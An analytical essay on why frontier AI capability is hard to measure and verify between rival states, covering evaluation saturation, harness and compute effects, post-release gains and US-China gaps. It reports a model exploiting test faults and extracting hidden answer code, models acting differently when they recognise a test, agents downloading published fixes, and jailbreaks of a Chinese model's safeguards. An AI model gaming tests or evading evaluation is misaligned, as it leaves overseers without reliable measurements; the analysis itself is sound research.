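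METR keeps running out of hard tasks. In January it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Its *February 2026 progress report* described the larger set as "now nearly saturated". METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, could handle tasks that take people 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

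Cheating makes capability measurements even less stable. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited faults in the tests instead of doing the tasks. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

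| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. METR had OpenAI's cooperation and access to the model's private reasoning, neither of which a foreign intelligence service would normally have. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so evaluators cannot assume that even an honest score will hold in use.

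In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The update also includes work that a computer cannot check automatically, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

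Performance in ordinary work is even harder to predict from the horizon. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that models reach 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since METR's times are those of a skilled newcomer, and a specialist who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Even if the full tenfold difference applied, the benchmark-based estimates would still be three to four times higher.

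METR has also tried measuring AI capability in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a model and a human expert would achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human figure rests largely on interviews with two contributors, and METR calls it very uncertain. To use this method, a military analyst would need a comparable human cost for each task of interest.

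### What a developer knows about its own model

Under New START, the United States and Russia each knew and declared how many warheads they had loaded on their own missiles. Even if an AI developer gave a rival its model's weights, training records and every test result, the rival would still lack a full list of what the model can do, because the developer does not have one either. Weapons can also surprise their owners, as the Mark 14 torpedo did, but a torpedo has one purpose, and its owner can learn whether it works by firing enough of them. People can ask a general AI model to do almost anything, and nobody can test every use in advance.

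Abilities that appear only rarely are especially easy to miss. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the highest scores came from answers that the models seldom gave, so the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one try. Suppose that a model can break into one kind of computer system on 2 percent of its attempts. A tester who makes six attempts, as METR does for each task, has an 11 percent chance of seeing even one success, and will probably conclude that the model cannot do it. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has an 87 percent chance of at least one success. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which real ones are not entirely. The developer's report that the model failed the test would be honest, but a rival who relied on it would be misled.

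Even with all its own data, Anthropic was unsure in 2026 how much its models were contributing to its research, and its view shifted within weeks. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models were yet compressing two years of research progress into one. METR's best guess for October was about that rate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. These statements do not flatly contradict one another, since METR's range began at 1.3 and the models improved in the meantime.

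### From a score to a military force

However well a model scores on benchmarks, it has no military effect until someone runs it for a military purpose, and the effect depends partly on how many copies they can run. Suppose country A has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model that finds an exploitable flaw in an enemy's software on 1 percent of its attempts. Country B has a better model that succeeds on 3 percent, but only enough chips for 10,000 copies. If every copy makes one attempt and no two find the same flaw, A finds 1,000 flaws and B finds 300, even though B's model would score higher on a benchmark. But if only the better model can do a task at all, running more copies of the weaker one doesn't help.

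The armed forces also have to adopt the model. A warship belongs to the navy from the day it enters service, but the leading AI models mostly belong to companies. An army must buy access, connect the model to its own data and equipment, check that the results are reliable and train people to use them. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Adoption matters for countable weapons too. In May 1940 the Allies had more tanks in the west than Germany did, but the Germans concentrated theirs in armoured divisions and coordinated them by radio. Delays in adopting AI are probably shortest in cyber operations, where the operators already work with software.

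### Two complete inventories

Suppose an analyst has a complete and accurate list of a rival's warships. The list shows the maximum number of ships the rival could send to sea this year, along with their guns, speed and range, and little of this can change quickly. It does not show how good the crews are or whether the torpedoes work, but it does rule out some threats, such as a carrier attack next month by a country with no aircraft carriers.

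Now suppose the list is of chips and shows 100,000 H100s. Each can do about 10^15 operations per second. If the rival used all of them for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, which is 35 times the EU's threshold. This gives the analyst an upper limit on the size of any training run in that period, and a rough limit on how many copies of a finished model the rival could run instead. If the stock were small, these limits would rule out some of the more alarming possibilities. But the list would not show how efficient the rival's methods are, which models it has already trained or what it uses them for. The rival could use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and look for flaws in foreign software the next.

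A list of chips is more like a list of shipyards than a list of ships. In 1909 the British Admiralty estimated how many battleships Germany could finish, largely from what its yards and gun factories could produce. Its estimate was far above what Germany built. The Admiralty could check its forecast as the ships appeared, but an analyst who counts chips may have no similar check. The count can also stay correct while a better training method doubles what the same chips can do.

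## How much can an AI model improve after its release?

People can get more out of a finished AI model by giving it better instructions, tools or software, letting it compute for longer, running many copies of it, or training it a little further. These post-release gains don't require training a new model from scratch. Adding warheads to existing missiles is similar, but observers can estimate a missile's maximum load from its test flights, while nobody knows how much an AI model can improve.

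AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes elicitation as experiments that "unlock or enhance" a trained model's latent abilities. Unlocking brings out an ability that the model already had at release but the test missed, so a higher score later only corrects the measurement. Enhancing adds something new, through further training or a technique that nobody had thought of at the time. Either way, the published score understated the rival's strength, but a better test at release could have prevented only the first kind of error.

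### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to put these gains on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They sorted the techniques into five types: tools such as a calculator or web browser, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training.

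A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a reading test, so the researchers estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 50 percent, and a new technique raises its score to 60 percent. If a similar model without the technique would need 5C to reach 60 percent, the "compute-equivalent gain" is 5C/C, or 5.

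In one experiment, researchers trained a copy of a language model to grade answers to mathematics problems. The original model then wrote 100 answers to each problem and submitted the one with the highest grade. A small model using this method beat a model trained with about 26 times as much compute. Training the grader took about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but answering each question took about 200 times as much compute as before.

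Most of the techniques in the review improved a model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's training compute at around $50 million, so 1 percent would be about $500,000.

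The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each estimate applies only to particular tests. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but gave no improvement on many other language tests. The researchers doubted a few extrapolated estimates because they were so large, including one above a million.

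The 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much a model released in 2026 can still improve. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so the score at release already includes much of the improvement that Davidson and colleagues counted as coming later.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people, so a score of 60 percent does not mean the model solved 60 percent of the games.

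In September 2026, on the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, using the same weights. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations to fit in its working memory.

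| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts, made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. The 99.9 percent run also cost less than the 62.7 percent run, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

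OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its own products keep it.

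The higher scores reflect better measurement. Sol could already play the games that well, and so could Astra when it scored 62.7 percent. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. ARC Prize now reports both scores, because the first compares models under equal conditions and the second tests each model with the features its developer built for it. An analyst who wants to know what capabilities a rival could use needs the second score.

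Readers can easily mistake gains from a harness for gains from the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, in which only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had published the comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra still had a very large lead, 62.7 percent to 7.8 percent.

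### How much does a harness usually add?

A jump of 37 points is unusual. The Standard harness removed a kind of memory that OpenAI's models had learned to rely on. Changing the harness tends to matter much less when the ordinary one already gives the model what it needs.

Some published differences between harnesses look large. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. But most such comparisons rest on a single run, and a model's results vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

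In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three harnesses, then repeated runs unchanged to see how much of the difference between harnesses was chance. Changing the harness altered the result on about 13 percent of the 45 hardest software repairs, and so did rerunning the same harness. On the larger set, most differences between harnesses were within 5 points, but the OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led another harness by 14 points with a different model.

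They also had to discard their early runs, because in 71 percent of those attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model had downloaded the published repair from the internet. A tool can therefore raise a model's score without improving the skill the test is supposed to measure.

Two other analyses seem to disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared results statistically across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used a different collection of results and found that harnesses explained more of the variation in performance for a given price than models did. In some cases, a different harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. A plausible reading is that a harness often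 has a bigger effect on what a result costs than on the best result a model can reach. Many of the harnesses in the second analysis were also designed for the benchmark on which they did well, and might do worse elsewhere.

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether newer versions of a harness make an existing model perform better, by running one unchanged model through 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source harness. They found no statistically significant improvement in the number of software faults the model repaired, but the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Because they tested each release on only 50 tasks, they could have missed a modest gain. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, researchers would detect a difference of a dozen points only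 about half the time.

Deliberate tuning works better. In *HarnessX* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly edited the harnesses that other models used, and success rates rose in 14 of 15 pairings of model and benchmark. These gains came after release, but they levelled off quickly. On one set of software repair tasks, every model peaked after two or three rounds of editing. GPT-5.4 gained nothing on a test of general assistance, because the changes needed to fix some of its failures conflicted with those needed to fix others.

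A tester with a decent harness may already have most of the gain that a better harness can provide. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares the developers' products with METR's own simpler harnesses by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 percent of the samples, or about half. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex came out ahead in only 14.5 percent.

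### More computation and more copies

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered much, because models got stuck before they reached it. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular report that newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

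AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this by task length. With 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models had an 80 percent chance of success on cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, 20 times as many, they had the same chance on tasks of about 14 hours, seven times as long. For another recent model, the task length rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

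The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, AISI found the trend about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. An analyst with only the small-budget scores would underestimate both a rival's current capability and how quickly it is improving. AISI uses the small budget in one series of tests to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

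Cyber tasks are a favourable case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models larger inference budgets than published tests usually allow and averaged the gains.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
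| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains have different causes. Testers already give models large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so the usual scores include most of the benefit. On HealthBench, the models started with a small budget and still gained almost nothing. According to AISI, extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little without clear feedback.

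The gains in the table may be larger than an ordinary user would see. The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models. On most of the benchmarks, a run also counted as a success if any of its submitted answers was correct, which would not help a user who cannot recognise the correct one. Someone attacking a computer system usually can, because the attack either works or doesn't.

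Each further gain takes much more computation. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), models kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but beyond a certain budget each tenfold increase added less than the one before. In AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, each tenfold increase added about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59 percent and required no technical skill from the person running the model. If each tenfold increase adds ten points, gaining twenty points takes 100 times the computation. A run that cost $10 would then cost $1,000, which is little for a government interested in one target but a lot for a tester who has to repeat every task several times for every model.

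Sometimes more computation doesn't improve a model's performance, or makes it worse. METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens on a set of mostly software-related tasks, and the model's time horizon barely changed. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open-weight models were most accurate on the AIME mathematics problems with about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and became less accurate as the budget grew.

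A user can also spend the computation on running many copies of a model. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a small coding model that wrote a million attempts per problem beat a model trained with 100 times as much compute that wrote a thousand. This works only if something can pick out the good attempts, which in this experiment was done mainly by testing the programs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten models, found that parallel attempts helped less than they might have because the models had trouble choosing the right answer among their own. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks where each step builds on earlier ones.

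Copies can also take different roles. In Triframe, one of METR's harnesses, one copy gives advice, several propose the next action and others rate the proposals. METR's preliminary results suggest that GPT-5 does better this way, while Opus 4.5 does better with a simple loop. It is hard to infer from such small groups, working on one task, how much a thousand copies could add by dividing up a large job.

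### Further training, and who can do it

Anyone with access to a model can write a better prompt or harness for it. Further training changes the weights, so outsiders can do it freely only with an open-weight model. The owner of a closed model decides how much further training to allow, and can monitor outsiders' use or cut off their access. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models "come with no undo button", so their developers can't take back the weights after release.

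In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how capable others might make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss after its release. Before the release, they trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyber attack. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cyber attack, they used hacking challenges. The trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already considered below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was only marginally better than other open-weight models.

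This is useful evidence that further training does not always produce a large improvement in capability. But OpenAI was judging its own release, and it could try only the methods known in August 2025. Someone can apply a better method to the same weights years later. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider the whole range of versions that others might make. Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what the most dangerous version could do.

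Owners of closed models have advantages too. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic can train Claude inside its own Claude Code harness and adjust the harness to suit the model, which nobody else can do without access to the weights. They cannot show that this explains Claude Code's strong results. Liu and Han also cite a finding that models trained for one harness lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another. An outsider who tests a closed model with a general harness may therefore find it much less capable than its owner does.

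### An illustration: estimating a rival's model a year later

Most of the ranges in this hypothetical example come from the studies above. Suppose a rival releases a model with a time horizon of two hours on a published test, but the publisher does not state the token budget or the harness. An analyst has to estimate the model's horizon a year later, assuming the rival has not trained a new model.

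The analyst starts with the error in the test itself. For example, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, or roughly a factor of two either way. A larger token budget might add nothing, as with Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, or multiply the horizon by seven, as in AISI's cyber tests. The analyst assumes that a better harness would at most double it. The analyst also allows up to a doubling from further training, but this is a guess, because none of these studies measures how much training lengthens the tasks a model can complete.

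| What the analyst allows for | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Published score only | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Error in the test (half to double) | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Larger token budget (1 to 7 times) | 1 hour | 28 hours |
| Better harness (1 to 2 times) | 1 hour | 56 hours |
| Further training (1 to 2 times) | 1 hour | 112 hours |

The top figure, nearly three working weeks, applies only if every uncertainty turns out in the rival's favour. A more moderate estimate uses the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2 × √7 × √2 × √2, or about 10.6 hours. The half-widths of the ranges, in natural logarithms, are 0.69, 0.97, 0.35 and 0.35. If the four uncertainties are independent, the combined half-width is the square root of the sum of the squares, 1.29, or a factor of about 3.6 either way. The resulting range is about 3 to 38 hours, all of it above the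 published score of two hours.

The uncertainties are probably not independent. A model often needs a harness that condenses long conversations to use a large token budget, so the gains from the harness and the larger budget may partly overlap. However, a rival with good engineers might achieve all the gains at once.

Much of the range does not depend on the passing year. The biggest factor in the table is the larger token budget, which the rival could have used on the day of the release, so the published test may not have measured ability the model already had. If the publisher had stated that the test used 50 million tokens and the developer's own harness, the analyst could drop most of the allowance for both, and the highest estimate would fall from 112 hours to about 8.

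If the model were open-weight, the analyst could download it and measure both effects, whatever the publisher had disclosed. The effect of further training would remain uncertain, because the rival could keep its improved version secret.

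## How much of a rival's AI programme can outsiders see?

A large AI programme needs enormous buildings, chips that only a few companies can make and thousands of skilled people. Most of the companies involved also want customers to know what their models can do, so much of the programme should be hard to hide. In 2025 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assumed that breakthroughs in AI would be fairly visible to rivals. Enough evidence now exists to check that assumption, and most of it concerns what Americans and their allies can see of China.

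### Buildings, power and chips

Each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. A site with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. It needs substations and power lines to supply that electricity, and because almost all of it turns into heat, the site also needs rows of chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Epoch AI tracks large data centres by finding the cooling equipment in satellite photographs, estimating how much heat it can remove and working back to the power that the chips can draw. Its researchers also read building permits and company announcements, which are easier to find in the United States than in China.

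Chip sales are another clue. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory they need. Anyone who knows what these companies have sold can put an upper limit on how many chips a country has bought from them. The method works less well for chips that China makes itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, DeepSeek is trying to replace foreign chips with Huawei's. If other Chinese companies do the same, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips.

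### Models that a rival can test

Ideas travel between the United States and China through published papers and people who change jobs. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, though a growing share now stay there to work. Most Chinese AI companies publish the weights of their best models, so American officials can download them and test what they can do.

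The US government tests Chinese AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it claimed the model was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have put it at most about two months behind Anthropic. CAISI tested the model and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. Z.ai made its claim in a passage about coding, so the two assessments don't measure quite the same thing, but CAISI's results made the model look considerably less alarming than Z.ai's publicity did. In April, CAISI's parent institute had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

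CAISI and AISI, its British counterpart, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. One test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting each of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2.

Quite small countries can run such tests. In AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46.

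Companies test their rivals too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for cautious releases, so they had reasons to find fault. But anyone with the hardware can repeat the tests, a check on biased estimates that Cold War governments rarely had.

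American companies keep the weights of their best models private, but Chinese companies can learn about those models by using them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a campaign of distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, in which Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude, mainly on software engineering and long tasks. A company that uses a model that much also learns a great deal about what it can do. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

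Testing gives little warning, though. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3 took Silicon Valley by surprise in July 2026 and went straight to third place in one widely used ranking. By September it was ninth, because American companies had released stronger models. Outsiders could measure it as soon as they could use it, but by then it was finished. Robert Jervis thought states could stay lightly armed if they had the kind of warning they get when a neighbour builds tanks. The release of a finished model doesn't give them that warning.

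### How far behind is China?

Independent testers disagree, within limits, about how far China trails the United States in AI capability. They would disagree much more widely if capability were completely opaque.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using models up to December 2025, it found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI also gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, but this is the gap between open-weight and closed models. The two comparisons overlap because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, but they differ because Google and OpenAI have also published weights and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

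AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber attack by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. Each model had five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. With 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 still matched the same American models. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Barry's more recent *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

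The largest figure comes from November 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that a gap of three to six months might grow to nine if American companies succeed in stopping distillation. The article also cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence", but that appears to be Barry's figure for cyber skills alone.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
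| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| Inc. Russia, citing CAISI's parent institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | About 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
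| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models, allowing for unreleased ones | About 9 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Forecast if distillation stops | Up to 9 months |

Part of the spread comes from the definition of a gap. Scores rise in jumps as models are released, so a new Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an older American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, lists three ways to handle this: measure from the American model with the next-lowest score, measure from the one with the next-highest score, or fit smooth lines through both countries' models. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about eight months behind counting from GPT-5 and five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. A straight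 line between the two American models reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which makes the gap a little under seven months.

Epoch AI's estimate of four months is also hard to square with its scores. The average gap was 8 points, which would take about seven months to make up at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds the best models have been gaining. The scores are uncertain too. The interval around Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is more than nine months of progress, although errors in the index probably affect rival models in similar ways and so matter less when comparing their scores.

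Estimates in percentages are much harder to interpret. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind American ones in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. It based this on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic scored 83.4. Stanford University's AI Index had already concluded in the spring that the gap had "effectively closed", at 2.7 percent, according to Business Today (2026). But in the November rankings that Tom's Hardware used, the best Chinese model had 47 points and the best American one had 65, a gap of 28 percent. The rankings test different abilities, and scores are close together on a benchmark that most leading models do well on. Nobody can tell from the percentages alone whether the Chinese companies are two months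 behind or ten.

None of these figures takes account of cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 45 times less. The Chinese model was about five months behind on the short cyber tasks, but someone planning to run thousands of copies might care more about the price.

Still, the estimates in months agree that the best released Chinese models are behind, usually by four to nine months. This is more agreement than the strongest version of the opacity argument would predict. The estimates are less reassuring for a government that wants to know how long it could safely pause. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She finds that tests have consistently shown China behind over the past year,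 but that many Americans still suspect it has a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss.

### What stays out of sight

Testers can only measure models they can access. ChinaTalk points out that Epoch AI dates a model by its release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often withhold their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead. This is the writer's personal estimate, and outsiders have no good way to improve on it.

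A change in release policy could therefore look like a change in the balance of power. If American companies held every new model back for six more months of safety testing, and Chinese progress continued as before, the average gap between release dates would shrink from seven months to one, even though every laboratory's capabilities would be the same as without the delay. But Chinese progress might slow, as ChinaTalk argues, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. An observer who watched only the releases would have trouble separating the delay's effect on release dates from its effect on Chinese progress.

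Chips are easier to count than to trace to a user. Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and a satellite can photograph a data centre in Malaysia but not show whose model is training inside. Smuggled chips are hard even to count. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Sometimes evidence of who was using the chips appears only after access is cut off. When the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting in 2026, data centres in the region had spare capacity, and Z.ai reportedly delayed some of its releases.

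An analyst with a perfect chip count but no tests of the finished models would have thought China was about twice as far behind the United States as it was. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such an advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured gap is about half that. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, though it had little evidence, and ChinaTalk thinks cheap second-hand training data and borrowed techniques also account for some of it.

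Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, but labels the figure speculative. Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, which came out half a year later. By these estimates, the American model took about 86 times as much compute, yet the two have almost the same score, 147.4 for Grok 4 and 148.2 for Kimi K2.5.

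How much computing power a model needs affects whether a country could train it in a secret data centre. If each H100 chip ran for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, Grok 4 would have needed about 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts. Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 1,700 chips and a little over 2 megawatts, roughly what 2,000 American homes use. Developers need several times more computing power for experiments than for the final run, but even a site using 10 or 20 megawatts could go unnoticed in an industrial district.

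A data centre that draws 200 megawatts would be hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the data centres for the most advanced models are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. A buried site would still have to release its heat through water or vents, where infrared cameras can detect it.

Outsiders have a mixed record of finding secret nuclear sites. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, which their intelligence services had found before Iran declared it. The next year North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges, in a building that satellites had been photographing for years. A rival with a secret AI programme would probably do better to follow North Korea's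 example than Iran's and put it inside an ordinary commercial data centre, where the power demand needs no explanation.

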